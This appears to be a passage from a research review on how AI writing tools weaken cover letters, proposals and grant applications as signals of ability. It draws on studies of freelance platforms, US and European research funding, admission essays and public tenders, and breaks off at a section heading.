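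Abbas Nejad and colleagues list several reasons why their results differ from these. The profiles on the platform averaged 70 words and described work experience, while the Dutch students wrote 430 words, mostly about their motivation. Only about a fifth of the platform's jobseekers came from English-speaking countries, and their profiles had almost three times as many errors per word as the students' letters. Error-correcting software therefore had more to fix, and the errors probably reflected poor English more often than poor ability. Cowgill and colleagues found that ChatGPT made evaluators more accurate about writers from non-English-speaking countries, possibly for the same reason.

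The year also matters. In 2021, employers had little reason to doubt that a well-written profile was the applicant's own work. By 2024, recruiters knew that many applicants used chatbots.

### Help for one applicant and help for everyone

The platform experiment measured the effect of helping some applicants but not their rivals. Such help can benefit the applicants who get it even if it would be useless or harmful when everyone has it.

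Suppose a hundred people apply for a job and fifty of them would do it well. Writing alone, 80% of the strong applicants and 30% of the weak ones produce a good letter. An employer who knows these rates will conclude that the writer of a good letter has a 73% chance of being strong, because 40 of the 55 good letters come from strong applicants. The writer of a poor letter has a 22% chance, because 10 of the 45 poor letters come from strong applicants.

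Now suppose one weak applicant uses a chatbot that always writes good letters. This raises the employer's estimate of her chance of being strong from 37% on average to 73%, since she would usually have written a poor letter herself. The employer loses hardly anything, because only one letter in a hundred is misleading.

If all hundred applicants use the chatbot, every letter is good, and the employer can only give each applicant a 50% chance of being strong. Compared with when everyone wrote alone, the employer's average estimate rises from 37% to 50% for weak applicants and falls from 63% to 50% for strong ones. The average across all applicants is 50% in both cases because better letters don't change how many applicants are strong. As with schooling in Spence's account, no applicant gains by being the only one to stop using the chatbot.

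With one job and a hundred applicants, the average applicant's chance of getting it stays at one in a hundred whatever the letters are like. Wiles and colleagues say their experiment can't show whether the people it helped took work from others. In the paper's first version they expected this effect to be small, because newcomers on the platform compete mostly with workers who already have a record there.

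The example depends on the signaling view. If poor letters mostly reflected weak English rather than weak ability, correcting them for everyone would remove noise and help the employer. Researchers could separate the two cases by giving the tool to every applicant in some markets and to none in others, then comparing how well the people hired performed. None of these experiments did that, but both effects can appear on the same platform. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that access to an AI cover-letter tool on a large online labour platform raised callbacks, while the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%.

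## Records from online hiring markets

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 came close to giving a whole market AI help at once, which none of those experiments did. Freelance job sites have records of what applicants wrote and whom employers chose before and after the release.

Freelancer.com, one of the largest online hiring markets, matches employers with freelancers for small online tasks such as fixing a website. An employer posts a job description and a budget range. Freelancers reply with a bid, which is the price they want, and a proposal, which works as a short cover letter. The site orders the applications mostly by each worker's record there, and shows the employer the bids, proposals, ratings and reviews. The employer can message some of the applicants before hiring one or none of them, and later rates any work done from one to five stars. Unlike the council's evaluators, these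 employers may consider past work.

The site also logs when a worker first opens a job post and when she applies, which shows roughly how long the proposal took. In April 2023 it gave workers on its more expensive plans a button that writes a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. The site records each use of the button, but employers can't see who used it.

### What a tailored proposal was worth

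Galdin and Silbert studied 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. These jobs drew 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers.

A language model measured tailoring by answering nine questions about each proposal, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five questions cover fit with the particular job, such as whether the writer has clearly read the post and understands how complex the task is. The other four cover things that could be the same in every application, such as clear English and relevant experience. The questions about fit count double, and the total runs from 0 to 18. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker gets no points for fit. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

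Galdin and Silbert then estimated how the score and the bid affected a worker's chance of winning the job, controlling for reputation, country and how early the worker saw the post. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher (about three points) helped as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. That is a large effect, given that the average bid was $149 and the average worker spent a minute and a half reading the post and writing. Employers valued fit much more than polish. A one-standard-deviation increase was worth about $27 on the questions about fit and less than $7 on the other four questions.

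The table compares the market before ChatGPT with the market from late March 2024, after workers and employers had about a year to get used to the site's AI tool.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut that helps as much as one more point | $9.20 | $3.30 |
| Price cut that helps as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
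| Price cut that helps as much as one standard deviation more reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Extra chance of a five-star job for each point | 1.7 percentage points | None |

The value of each point in a proposal's score fell by almost two thirds. The value of a standard deviation fell less because scores became more spread out. Proposals written with the site's tool averaged 11.9 points, which few workers had reached by hand. Before ChatGPT, the highest scorers won jobs nearly four times as often as the average applicant.

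The last row suggests that employers had good reason to stop paying. Before ChatGPT, a higher score predicted that a hired worker would finish the job with five stars, even among workers with similar bids and reputations. About two fifths of that link disappeared once Galdin and Silbert controlled for the time each worker had spent on the proposal, so effort accounted for much of the score's predictive value. In 2024 the score no longer predicted good work, but time spent still did, almost as well as before. Employers can't see that time, however, and can no longer infer it from the score. Among proposals written with the AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

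Employers rated only the workers they chose, and Galdin and Silbert had 8,185 such cases in the earlier period but only 1,659 in the later one. The later estimate is still precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one.

### Simulating a market without the written signal

Nobody observes a freelancer's ability directly, so these records don't show how much worse employers' choices became. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market and used it to infer ability from behaviour.

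In the model, each worker has an ability and a cost, which is the lowest payment she would accept for the job. Putting effort into a proposal is easier for workers with more ability, as schooling is in Spence's example. Each worker chooses a bid and an amount of effort. More effort raises the tailoring score on average, though luck also affects it, and employers use the score to estimate ability.

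A worker's cost of doing a job can be inferred from her bid if she chose the bid that maximizes her expected profit. Suppose she bids $140 and has a 2% chance of winning, and each extra dollar would cut that chance by 0.02 percentage points. Bidding one dollar more would gain her two cents on average, because she would receive the extra dollar 2% of the time. It would also lose her, on average, 0.02% of her profit on the job. At her best bid, the gain and loss are equal, so her profit on the job is $100 and her cost is $40.

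Effort reveals ability in a similar way. If two workers would gain equally from a better proposal, but one stops after thirty seconds and the other after three minutes, the second must find effort easier, so the model rates her as more able. The measure is indirect, because a mediocre coder with a free evening might also take three minutes. Some evidence supports it, since workers the model rated as more able finished more of their jobs with five stars.

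Reputation, country and time of arrival explain only about 3% of the differences in workers' ability, by one estimate, so an employer who can't learn from proposals has little other information about ability. More able workers also tend to have higher costs, with an estimated correlation of 0.19, so they can't easily win by bidding low.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market, but with proposals that take no effort to write. Everyone can produce a perfect proposal, so employers ignore proposals, and workers compete on price and reputation. The share of hires going to the most able fifth of workers falls by 19%, and the share going to the least able fifth rises by 14%. These are relative changes, so if the top fifth had won 30 of every 100 jobs, it would now win about 24. Able workers with high costs lose the most, with their chance of winning a job falling by 24%.

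Employers hire weaker workers but pay about 5% less, so their gains from the market rise by less than 1%. Workers' gains fall by 4%, even though they no longer spend effort on writing. If abler workers had charged less, employers choosing on price would still have hired many of them.

The $26 premium and its decline come from real hiring decisions, but the 19% and 14% come from the simulation. The simulation removes the signal entirely, although employers in 2024 still paid something for tailoring, and it leaves out everything else AI changed, including how well a weak coder can do the job. In the real market, the average winning bid fell from $113 to $108, about as much as in the simulation. This only weakly supports the simulation, because the average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and more competition could lower prices by itself. The share of jobs that employers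 filled and the share that workers completed hardly changed.

### What the site's AI writer did

In a second study of Freelancer.com, *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) focused on the AI writing button. Their data covered 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by the words a letter and a job post share, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere.

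Workers on cheaper plans didn't get the button, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose tailoring rose by 0.03 after the launch in letters from workers with access and by 0.01 in letters from workers without it. The estimated effect of access would be the difference, 0.02, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption would be wrong if the groups were already changing at different rates. Workers with access were far more active, sending 19 applications in a typical working week against two, but before the launch both groups wrote similarly tailored letters and won jobs at similar rates.

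OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks before the button appeared, and active freelancers may have taken up GPT-4 faster than others. Cui and colleagues assume that GPT-4's effect had settled within a month. On that assumption, access to the button raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. Workers with access used the button for only 19% of their letters, so the effect of using it was much larger, about 1.3 standard deviations.

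Weaker writers gained more. A worker whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained less than half as much as the average worker. This compression agrees with what Doshi and Hauser found for stories and what Abbas Nejad and colleagues found for cover letters.

It is less clear that the button helped workers get noticed. The first version of the paper reported that access to the button raised callbacks (private messages from an employer to an applicant). The revised version of November 2026 estimates a 5% increase but calls it only suggestive, because small differences in the two groups' earlier trends could explain it.

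Cui and colleagues' evidence on employers is stronger. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The callback link fell by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for letters written without it. Workers who still wrote their own letters therefore lost part of the reward for tailoring them, although some letters written without the button were probably written with ChatGPT, which the site can't detect. The decline began within a month. It was 51% among employers who had hired on the site in the previous three months and 29% among the rest.

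This part of the study has no control group, since every employer faced the new letters. Some of the decline may be due to GPT-4 or news about chatbots rather than the button.

Wharton economist Judd Kessler told Fortune (2026) that as the tool spread, employers "stopped relying on cover letters in their hiring decisions." His account fits the result for job offers, but about half of the link between tailoring and callbacks remained. Galdin and Silbert also found that tailoring still helped applicants win jobs a year later.

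Employers turned to workers' past records instead. The link between reputation and callbacks grew by 22%, although reputation did not count for more in the final choice. In Galdin and Silbert's data, too, the value of a good reputation rose by about two thirds. Cui and colleagues found no change in average winning bids or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. They suggest that reviews made up for some of the information that letters had lost.

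The data can't show whether employers hired equally able people. If Galdin and Silbert are right that reputation is a poor guide to ability, employers who relied on it would have made worse choices without necessarily noticing. Steady completion rates are some evidence against a large decline in the ability of those hired, but AI may have helped weaker workers finish jobs they would once have failed.

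### Price and skill on Upwork

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied a rival site, Upwork, over a longer period, following 49,610 freelancers who won 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They had the freelancers' profiles and contracts but not their proposals, so they examined which parts of a profile predict demand.

For each quarter, the researchers predicted how many contracts each worker would win from the worker's self-description, credentials, reputation and hourly price. To measure how much each of the four contributed, they fitted the prediction with every combination of them and averaged how much it changed when they added each one. They then compared trades in which chatbots can do much of the work, such as translation, with trades in which chatbots can do very little.

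After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by about 8% in the most exposed trades, relative to unexposed ones. Each of the three accounted for about a third of the fall. The contribution of price rose by about 1%. In the last year of data, the combined fall was 10% and the rise in price's contribution was 2%.

Siddiq and Zhang read this as commoditization. If employers expect AI to make everyone's work similar, they have less reason to pay for a strong worker and more reason to hire a cheaper one. On this account, employers lose interest in skill itself, whereas on Freelancer.com they lost one way of detecting it. A chatbot can rewrite a self-description but can't supply a degree or five years of good reviews, so easier writing alone wouldn't explain why credentials and reputation began to matter less.

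The measure makes this hard to establish, though. The four contributions must add up to predicted demand, which fell by about 7% in the most exposed trades, so at least one of them had to fall. A profile also reveals a worker's trade, so if clients buy fewer translations, a translator's profile will predict fewer contracts even if clients choose between translators exactly as before.

In the most exposed trades, the gap in demand between workers with strong and weak profiles narrowed by 6% more than in unexposed trades, and by 10% more in the last year. Demand also shifted from more expensive to cheaper workers, but the shift is clear only in the last year, when it reached 8%.

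Part of this narrowing may come from how contracts are measured. Siddiq and Zhang use the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts, on which a 10% loss counts as 0.095 for someone with ten contracts but only 0.051 for someone with one. The gap would therefore look smaller even if everyone lost the same percentage of contracts. The shift towards cheaper workers is better evidence for commoditization, because price and profile strength are barely correlated in these data.

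Results from the two sites also differ on reputation and price. Reputation came to matter more to employers on Freelancer.com, and their response to price barely changed, while on Upwork reputation came to matter less and price somewhat more. The Freelancer.com studies compare hiring before and after AI within a few kinds of work and end in 2023 and 2024, while the Upwork study compares trades and runs to 2026. Employers may have relied more on reviews at first and less later, as AI took over more of the work, or the Upwork result may partly reflect falling demand in whole trades.

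### Alike, or only cheaply tailored?

Galdin and Silbert point out that proposal scores became more spread out, and so reject the idea that AI made all proposals look the same. Employers could still tell proposals apart but could no longer learn much from the differences. A score of 12 might come from a careful worker or from one who generated the proposal with a single click. The same thing can happen in Cowgill and colleagues' model.

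The spread of scores doesn't rule out homogenization, however, because both Freelancer.com studies compare proposals with the job post and not with each other. Ten proposals from one tool could share the same opening, plan and closing line and all score 12. Hand-written proposals in the same pool would keep the overall spread wide.

Tailoring letters to the same job post makes them only slightly more alike. If two letters each have a similarity of s to the post and otherwise nothing in common, their similarity to each other is s². By Cui and colleagues' measure, using the button raised the average similarity to the post from about 0.11 to 0.29, which would raise the similarity between two such letters from about 0.01 to 0.08. Any further similarity would have to come from phrasing and structure that recur in the tool's output, which neither study measured.

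Most of the direct claims that applications look alike come from recruiters. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, spoke to about a dozen tech hiring managers, recruiters and lawyers, who said that cover letters had become too similar to be useful. One manager said the letters he gets have the "same wording, same structure, same 'I am excited to apply' tone."

These interviews are with people a journalist chose. They include no count of letters and no comparison with letters from before 2022, many of which also said that the writer was excited to apply. Recruiters may also remember the clumsy AI letters and miss the good ones, since recruiters in Abbas Nejad and colleagues' experiment couldn't tell which letters involved AI. The manager rarely reads a letter unless the CV already stands out, so his complaint is good evidence that he has stopped trusting letters, but weaker evidence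 about how similar they are.

Employers use AI as well, which can make job posts more uniform. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), an online labour market offered a random group of employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. Those employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of matches didn't rise. The extra posts came from people who were less serious about hiring, and the group's posts were more generic. A generic post gives applicants less to respond to, so even a conscientious worker would find it harder to tailor a proposal.

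### How far freelance jobs speak for ordinary hiring

The jobs in Galdin and Silbert's sample paid about $110 on average, and proposals took a minute or two. An employer who chooses badly on such a job loses a few days and a small sum. A company filling a permanent post reads longer applications and interviews several people, so it relies less on any one text. The loss of the written signal might therefore do less damage in ordinary hiring.

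The harm could also be greater in other settings. Freelancers' reviews gave employers something else to look at, and Cui and colleagues expect worse effects where no such record exists, as in college admissions or hiring people who have never had a job. Freelancer.com also limits how many applications each worker can send in a month, which most employers can't do. In the simulation, employers came out even because competition drove bids down, but a firm that offers a fixed salary would pay the same for a weaker recruit and bear the loss itself.

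How employers respond seems more likely to carry over beyond these markets than the size of the effects. Employers started to discount letters within weeks, without knowing which ones AI had written. In Abbas Nejad and colleagues' study, better letters didn't win more interviews from recruiters at large companies either.

Newcomers lose the most when employers rely less on cover letters and more on past work, because they have no reviews and a careful letter used to be one of the few ways they could stand out. On Freelancer.com, workers who had never won a job on the site sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards.

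## Records from research grants, university admissions and public tenders

Research grants have much higher stakes than small freelance jobs. A Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research, gives an early-career scientist €1.5 million over five years, and the application can take months. Reviewers also read it much more closely than a client reads a pitch, so the writing might remain a more reliable signal. This is hard to check because funders publish summaries of the proposals they accept and keep the rest confidential.

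Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, got round this by obtaining abstracts from two large US research universities. The abstracts covered every proposal, funded or not, that the universities' staff had submitted to two federal funders for projects due to start between 2021 and 2025. About 1,600 proposals went to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of science, and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The researchers also collected the public abstracts of 57,000 NSF awards and 74,000 NIH awards from across the country.

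### Estimating AI use from word choice

Nobody recorded which applicants had used AI, so Qian and colleagues estimated AI use from the words in each abstract. For each funder, they took 6,000 abstracts of grants that started in 2021, before ChatGPT. They had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and then expand the points into a new abstract. Then they counted how often each word appeared in the original abstracts and in the new ones. GPT-3.5 used "crucial" and "comprehensive" more often than the scientists did, while the scientists more often used plain words such as "work" and "help".

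They then treated any new text as a mixture of the two kinds of writing:

(1 − α) × human text + α × AI text

Here α (alpha) is the share of sentences that AI wrote or changed, and its estimate is the value that makes the observed words most likely. Suppose "crucial" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a new batch, the estimate is 10%, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. The real method combines evidence from many words.

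The estimates were flat until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023. Individual abstracts fell into two groups, with α near zero in one and roughly 10% to 15% in the other.

The method detects wording, so it can miss important uses of AI. A scientist who gets an idea from a chatbot and writes it up herself will have an α near zero, while one who asks a chatbot to tidy the abstract for her own idea will have a high α.

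### Closer to last year's winners

Qian and colleagues measured how unusual each project was using an embedding model built for scientific texts. They calculated the average distance between each project's abstract and the abstracts of all the projects the same funder had supported the year before, then ranked each year's abstracts from 0 (closest) to 100 (most distinctive).

Abstracts with a higher α were less distinctive in all four sets of data. Abstracts with high AI involvement (the 75th percentile of α) ranked about 5 places out of 100 lower in distinctiveness than those with low involvement (the 25th) for NSF awards, and about 4 places lower for NIH awards. These figures compare proposals by the same scientist, so a scientist's usual topic or general ability can't explain the difference.

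AI style alone probably can't explain the similarity to earlier awards either. Qian and colleagues found that abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5 were, on average, almost the same distance from earlier awards as the originals. Scientists also didn't move to new topics, since proposals with more AI involvement were no further from the same scientists' earlier proposals. They seem to have stayed in their own fields and pitched projects more like those the funder had recently supported.

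The result depends somewhat on the model used to detect AI. Qian and colleagues repeated the analysis with texts rewritten by Claude, Llama and Gemini, and the link between AI involvement and distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant in the Gemini version. They suggest that scientists in 2023 were mostly using ChatGPT, so a later model doesn't represent their writing well. This is plausible, but the Claude model they used also came out after 2023 and gave much the same results as GPT-3.5.

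Like the Freelancer.com studies, this study doesn't compare rival entries with each other. But average distance from last year's awards is roughly distance from their centre, and proposals that all move towards one centre usually end up closer together. Still, a shift of 5 places is small, and reviewers might not notice it.

### Did AI help proposals win?

Among NIH proposals by the same scientist, high AI involvement was associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than low involvement. At NSF there was no significant difference, but there were too few proposals to rule out a modest one.

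The NIH pattern fits a competition that, in Raghavan's terms, doesn't penalise sameness. In such a competition, applicants have no reason to avoid a tool that makes their proposals more like last year's awards. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers may favour safe projects that lead steadily to papers, and that AI may help applicants present their work that way. They call this speculative because they didn't test it.

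Comparing scientists with themselves removes fixed differences between people but not differences between one person's proposals. A scientist might use AI mainly for her safest projects, which would have done well anyway. She might use it to polish a resubmission after reviewers have told her what to fix, and win because of the fixes. Someone whose career is taking off might use more AI and win more grants at the same time. Qian and colleagues therefore present their results as correlations. Both universities are large research institutions, and AI help might affect applicants from smaller ones differently.

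Even if AI accounts for all 4 points, they measure an advantage over rivals who used less AI. The error-checker experiment with online jobseekers measured the same kind of advantage.

Qian and colleagues also checked whether the winning projects were worse. Among NIH awards that started in 2023 and 2024, those with high AI involvement produced about 5% more papers than those with low involvement, but not reliably more papers that were highly cited. At NSF there was no significant difference. If AI had been getting weak projects past NIH's reviewers, one might expect fewer papers, so this is mild evidence against a large loss of screening accuracy. The evidence is only mild because scientists who write proposals with AI probably write papers with it too, and because the data cover just the first year or two of each grant.

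### Why awards alone can't show who gains

Records of funded projects are much easier to get. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted how often 68 words and phrases that language models overuse appeared in 221,425 grant abstracts. The grants were awarded between late 2017 and mid-2026 by NSF, NIH and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder.

| Funder | Marker words per 100,000 before ChatGPT | After | Increase |
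|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 275 | 417 | 52% |
| NIH | 267 | 339 | 27% |
| UKRI | 224 | 344 | 54% |

The increase was largest in technology and computing and smallest in fields such as the humanities and environmental science. Liu and Shu found that longer texts can have more similar embeddings, but the abstracts didn't get noticeably longer, so length shouldn't have affected Qian and colleagues' distances.

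Marker words are becoming a less reliable sign of AI use. In the latest quarters, their frequency fell well below its peak at NSF and UKRI but kept rising at NIH. Applicants to NSF and UKRI may have cut back on AI, but Naser points out that newer models may use fewer of these words, or that applicants may have learned to delete them.

Awards alone can't show whether AI helps people win, even if the word counts are accurate. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals and makes 100 awards, 30 of them to applicants who used AI. The table gives three situations that would produce this result.

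| Proposals written with AI | Success rate with AI | Success rate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20% | 8.2% |
| 300 | 10% | 10% |
| 600 | 5% | 17.5% |

AI users do better in the first case, equally well in the second and much worse in the third. Someone who sees only the 100 awards can't tell which case is real. An increase over time is also ambiguous, because it could mean that more applicants use AI or that reviewers have come to favour it. This is why the 5,700 proposals from two universities are more informative about selection than the 221,425 awards.

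### The rush for European grants

Application numbers are often public even when the applications aren't. The ERC's 2027 Starting Grant call closed in October 2026 with 7,710 applications, up from 4,807 in the previous call, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). The ERC expects to award 373 grants, down from 421, so the success rate should fall from 8.8% to about 4.8%. The smaller budget explains part of the fall, since awarding 373 grants in the previous call would have lowered its success rate to 7.8%.

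ERC president Maria Leptin said that language models help applicants write proposals much faster, and warned that scientists who rely on the same algorithms could produce a mass of similar, empty text. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026), which reports her remarks, adds that the ERC can't determine how much of the text machines wrote. Her warning about sameness is therefore still untested on these applications.

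Wider eligibility is a simpler explanation that could also account for much of the increase in applications. The ERC used to accept people who had finished their PhD between two and seven years earlier, and it now accepts anyone up to ten years after, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026). This doubled the window from five years to ten. If people applied at the same rate in every year after their PhD, the new rule alone would have doubled the number of applications, which is more than the actual rise. The rate is probably lower in the earliest years, because few scientists are ready to lead a €1.5 million project straight after a PhD.

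The new rule can't account for all the recent growth. Under the old rule, applications had already risen by 13% and then by 22.4%, according to the ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025). Another rise of 22.4% would have brought the total to about 5,900, so the new rule and any change in the underlying growth rate would account for only the other 1,800 or so applications. Other ERC schemes grew too. Applications for Advanced Grants, which go to established scientists, rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026.

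AI may have caused some of this rise, but so may a shortage of research funding. Governments in several European countries have cut research budgets, and some scientists struggling to get funding in the United States have started applying to the ERC. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon found a similar rise across 12 other funders in several countries, where applications were on average 57% higher in 2025 than in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). Rees and Wilsdon think it is not yet possible to say exactly how much of the increase is due to AI.

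A large increase in applications doesn't by itself make a funder choose worse. If quality follows a bell curve, the top 8.8% of applicants average 1.8 standard deviations above the pool's mean, and the top 4.8% average 2.1 above it. If the newcomers are as good as the usual applicants, the ERC could therefore pick a stronger group than before. Its selection gain would shrink only if screening accuracy fell by more than about an eighth.

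Accuracy could well fall that much, because the ERC's reviewers have less time for each proposal. Some panels must now assess more than 250 proposals, where they used to assess 50 to 150, and the ERC no longer requires them to discuss every one in depth.

It is also uncertain whether the new applicants are as good as earlier ones. *Wissenschaft im Antragsmodus* (Think Ordo!, 2026), a German commentary on the ERC's figures, argues that easier writing attracts projects with little chance of success, but also excellent scientists who used to find applying too much work. It predicts that reviewers will learn less from the text and so rely more on publications and university names, much as employers on Freelancer.com turned to reviews. An unknown postdoc with an unusual idea would then lose out to an established group.

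### Fellowship scores that bunch near the top

The clearest sign of compression comes from another EU scheme, the Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, which pay researchers to work in another country. Reviewers score each proposal out of 100, and those below 70 are rejected. In 2024, 7,993 of 10,212 proposals reached 70, so about 22% failed, according to *Auswertung des Bewerbungsaufrufs HE-MSCA-Postdoctoral Fellowships (PF)-2024*, a report on the call by the German advice office NKS MSC. In 2025 only about 5% failed, as Bulla and Mikula report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*.

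Scores at the top bunched as well. The European Commission's *MSCA-IF-2019*, a table of results for the scheme's predecessor, shows that 18.5% of physics proposals scored 90 or more in 2019. In 2025, 51.5% did. The score needed for funding in physics rose from 92 in 2024 to 97 in 2025. Part of that rise follows from the fall in the success rate from about 16% to under 10%. But the margin between funded and unfunded proposals was also narrow, with about 160 physics proposals scoring 97 or more and nearly 90 others scoring between 96 and 97.

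Bulla and Mikula argue that, because of AI, how well a proposal reads no longer indicates how good its science is, and that funding decisions now resemble a lottery. Munger, in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, calls their data "open-and-shut evidence that the system is broken."

Two other explanations are possible, but the first, that the new applicants were very good, can be largely ruled out. Proposals rose by 64% in 2025, which the European Commission puts down to more applicants from outside the EU (Science Business, *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*). Extra applicants can't reduce the number of bad proposals, yet that number fell from about 2,200 to about 1,000. Unless many of the weaker applicants stopped applying, either people who would once have failed were writing better proposals or reviewers were marking more generously.

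The second explanation, generous marking, is harder to rule out. Applicants to the 2023 and 2024 calls already had ChatGPT, yet Munger describes the scores from 2018 to 2024 as following a steady trend. If AI caused the jump, AI or the way applicants used it must have changed between the 2024 and 2025 calls. Models improved a lot between those calls, and more people may have learned to use them for whole proposals. A change in how reviewers mark could also produce a sudden jump. But it would probably have affected all fields about equally, and Munger notes that physics changed much more than the social sciences. AI is the more likely main cause, but having the same reviewers mark old and new proposals would provide much better evidence.

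Compressed scores matter because grant reviewers were already not very accurate. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), a test of whether AI could mark British grant applications, found an average correlation of only 0.24 between two human reviewers of the same application. If reviewers agree only because they recognise the same real quality, the average mark of three reviewers has a correlation of about 0.70 with that quality. If AI then halves the visible differences between proposals while reviewers make the same errors as before, the correlation falls to about 0.44. At the ERC's success rates, the winners' average quality would fall from 1.27 to 0.91 standard deviations above the average applicant's, despite the larger pool.

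Nobody knows whether AI has halved the visible differences between candidates, but the calculation shows that the harm from compressing them could easily outweigh the benefit of a bigger pool. The fellowship records can't show whether it has, because they contain scores but no measure of how good the resulting science was.

### Admission essays

Selective American universities ask applicants for personal essays. *Large Language Models, Social Demography, and Hegemony* (Alvero and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 25,000 essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with more than 150,000 that applicants had sent to a large public university system and to an engineering programme at an elite private university. The models answered the same questions as the applicants. The students' writing style varied more than the models' did, and the AI essays most resembled those of male students from privileged backgrounds.

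Telling the model who the applicant is hardly helped to avoid this in a simple test. *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2025) compared essays by 30,000 applicants to a selective university with two sets of AI essays. Models wrote one set from the question alone and the other with details of an applicant's sex, race, home area and whether their parents had gone to college. The two AI sets were more like each other than like the students' essays, and the models didn't write like real students from the groups they were told to represent.

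These comparisons probably exaggerate how alike real AI-assisted essays are. A description such as "a first-generation student from Texas" fits thousands of people, while a real applicant can tell a chatbot about the summer she ran her uncle's food truck. Essays about different lives can share a style and still be easy to tell apart, just as cleaning bids with the same layout can list different staff numbers. The harm would come if admissions officers judged maturity or writing ability by style, which anyone can get from a chatbot.

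University applicants rarely have the work records that employers on Freelancer.com turned to, but school grades and test scores are a partial substitute. Universities are also better placed than most employers to measure how much AI has weakened written applications, because they later see how admitted students perform. If essay marks predicted university grades before ChatGPT but not afterwards, that would be close to what Galdin and Silbert found for freelancers. This comparison would leave out rejected applicants, and AI use now distorts grades too.

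### Public tenders

There is much less evidence on public tenders, and it seems to consist mainly of practitioners' expectations, such as Anja Beriro's view that AI-written bids could well look alike. Measuring properly whether bids have become more alike would require the full text of winning and losing bids from before and after ChatGPT's release. But bids contain commercial secrets, and buyers usually publish little more than the winner's name and the price, so researchers would have to persuade councils to share bids, as Qian and colleagues persuaded universities to share proposals.

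Similar bids in a public tender can be a sign of collusion, which is mostly not a concern with similar grant proposals. Firms sometimes rig a tender by agreeing in advance who will win and having the others submit bids meant to lose. One person often writes several of the bids, so competition authorities advise buyers to look for identical passages and shared mistakes. Honest rivals that use the same AI model could also submit bids with identical passages.

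Suppose 2% of all pairs of bids come from colluding firms. Those pairs share a suspicious passage 60% of the time, while honest pairs do so 0.5% of the time. If a buyer finds a shared passage, the chance of collusion is then about 71%. If chatbots raise the rate among honest pairs to 10%, that chance falls to about 11%, and investigators would spend most of their time on innocent firms.

These rates are invented, but there is some evidence that the effect is real. In Padmakumar and He's study, essays repeated more phrases when writers had InstructGPT's help, and copy-detection software looks for such repetition. Bids written entirely by a model from the same tender documents would probably overlap more.

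AI also makes it easier for colluding firms to hide, since a chatbot can reword one losing bid five ways in a minute. If only 20% of colluding pairs still shared a passage, the chance of collusion in the example would drop from 11% to 4%. Buyers would do better to look for signs a shared chatbot wouldn't produce, such as the same phone number in two bids, files last saved by the same person, or prices that differ by a fixed percentage on every line.

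## Evidence that candidates from one model fail together

Firms that use the same chatbot can still fail a buyer together after the competition is over, even if they don't collude. The council divided its schools among four firms to protect itself if one failed, but it lost that protection because all four had taken the same error from the model. A council that keeps a runner-up in reserve, or a medical funder that backs several routes to one vaccine, faces the same risk.

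The winners may also share only part of their risk. Suppose a funder backs three projects, each with a 0.1 chance of failing, and half of that risk comes from an assumption that all three applicants took from the same AI model. The assumption is wrong with probability 0.05, in which case all three projects fail. Otherwise, each fails independently with probability 0.053. Each project's overall chance of failing is still about 0.1, but the chance of losing all three is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 0.05. The table compares this with the cases where the projects share none of their risk and all of it.

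| Cause of failure | All three fail | None fails | If one fails, chance that a given other one does too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 73% | 10% |
| Half shared | 5% | 81% | 53% |
| Fully shared | 10% | 90% | 100% |

Sharing half of the risk makes the funder fifty times as likely to lose everything. The last column also applies to a council that keeps a runner-up in case the winning firm fails. If the winner fails and half the risk is shared, the runner-up is more likely than not to fail as well. But shared risk also makes it more likely that nothing fails, so it would suit a buyer who needs every supplier to succeed.

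### Models that choose the same wrong answer

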